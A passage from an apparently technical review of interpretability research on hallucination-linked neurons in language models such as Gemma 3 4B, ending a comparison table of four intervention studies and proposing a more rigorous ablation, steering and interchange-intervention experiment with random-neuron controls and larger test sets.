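| Component | Neurons with positive weights in a sparse classifier | 7 or 9 neurons with non-zero weights | Neurons and directions in one layer | 30 to 224 neurons for each citation field |
| Replacement | Activity × 0 to 3 | Activity × 0 or 2 | Steering at several strengths | Activity × 0, 0.5, 2 or 4 |
| Control for the intervention | None reported | Random neurons from the same layers | Random neurons and unrelated directions | Random neurons, for suppression only |
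| Outcome | Four kinds of compliance | Share of correct answers | Correctness of medical answers | Accuracy of each field |
| Result | Compliance mostly rose with activity | Suppression cost 2.4 points in Gemma, random neurons 1.4 | No significant advantage over random neurons | Suppression helped two fields, amplification harmed all five |
| Natural activations checked? | No, only suggested as an explanation | No | No | No, only the output format |
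| Compensation tested? | No | No | No | No |
| Specific variable tested? | No | No | No | Partly, through effects on other fields |

### An experiment that would fill the gaps

Gemma 3 4B is the natural choice of model because both the original study and the repeat used it. The experiment needs three separate sets of questions for selecting neurons, choosing settings and running the final test, with different people, places and works in each. Every set should include some questions the model answers correctly, some it answers falsely and some it declines to answer.

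1. Select neurons from their activity at the last token of the prompt, before the answer exists. Keep those with positive weights, and choose *λ* without using the outcome of any intervention. Select a second set from the answer tokens, as Gao and colleagues did, to see whether the timing matters.
2. For each set, form a larger group that adds every neuron with a correlation above 0.7 to a selected one. Draw at least 100 random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer and similar average contributions.
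3. Replace the neurons' activity with its mean over all three kinds of question, then repeat with zeros and with values from other prompts. Scale the activity around the mean in small steps, and check at each step whether the resulting activations are natural.
4. Record the shares of correct, false and declined answers, with a human check of a sample from every condition. Measure the logit difference between the false answer and the true one as well, and the loss on unrelated text.
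5. Calculate direct effects, and compare them with total effects. Freeze later layers where the two differ, and use conditional co-ablation to search for stand-ins beyond the correlated group.
6. Run the same interventions on FaithEval. If amplifying H-neurons raises compliance there and amplifying random neurons doesn't, the original result holds, and the intervention demonstrably works.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of sparse-autoencoder features in multiple-choice questions, already follows part of this plan. It tests each feature with zero ablation, mean ablation and steering at three strengths, and compares it with random features that are active in the same run. Its results also show why individual responses matter. In the group of selected features whose average effect grew most clearly with steering strength, the effect grew at every step in only 51.8%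 of 8,256 cases, compared with 46.6% for random features.

The last part of the experiment would use interchange interventions to test what the neurons carry. On a question that the model answers falsely, the experimenter would set the neurons to the values they have on a similar question that the model declines. If the neurons carry a pressure to answer, the model should now decline. The experimenter would then repeat the test with values from a different question that the model also answers falsely. The model should still answer, and its answer shouldn't drift towards the second question's. The experimenter should report the share of correct predictions, or IIA, separately for the two kinds of pair.

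The test set has to be larger than those in existing studies. If an intervention changes 10% of verdicts, detecting a two-point change in the rate of false answers takes about 2,000 different questions, four times as many as Cavus and colleagues used.
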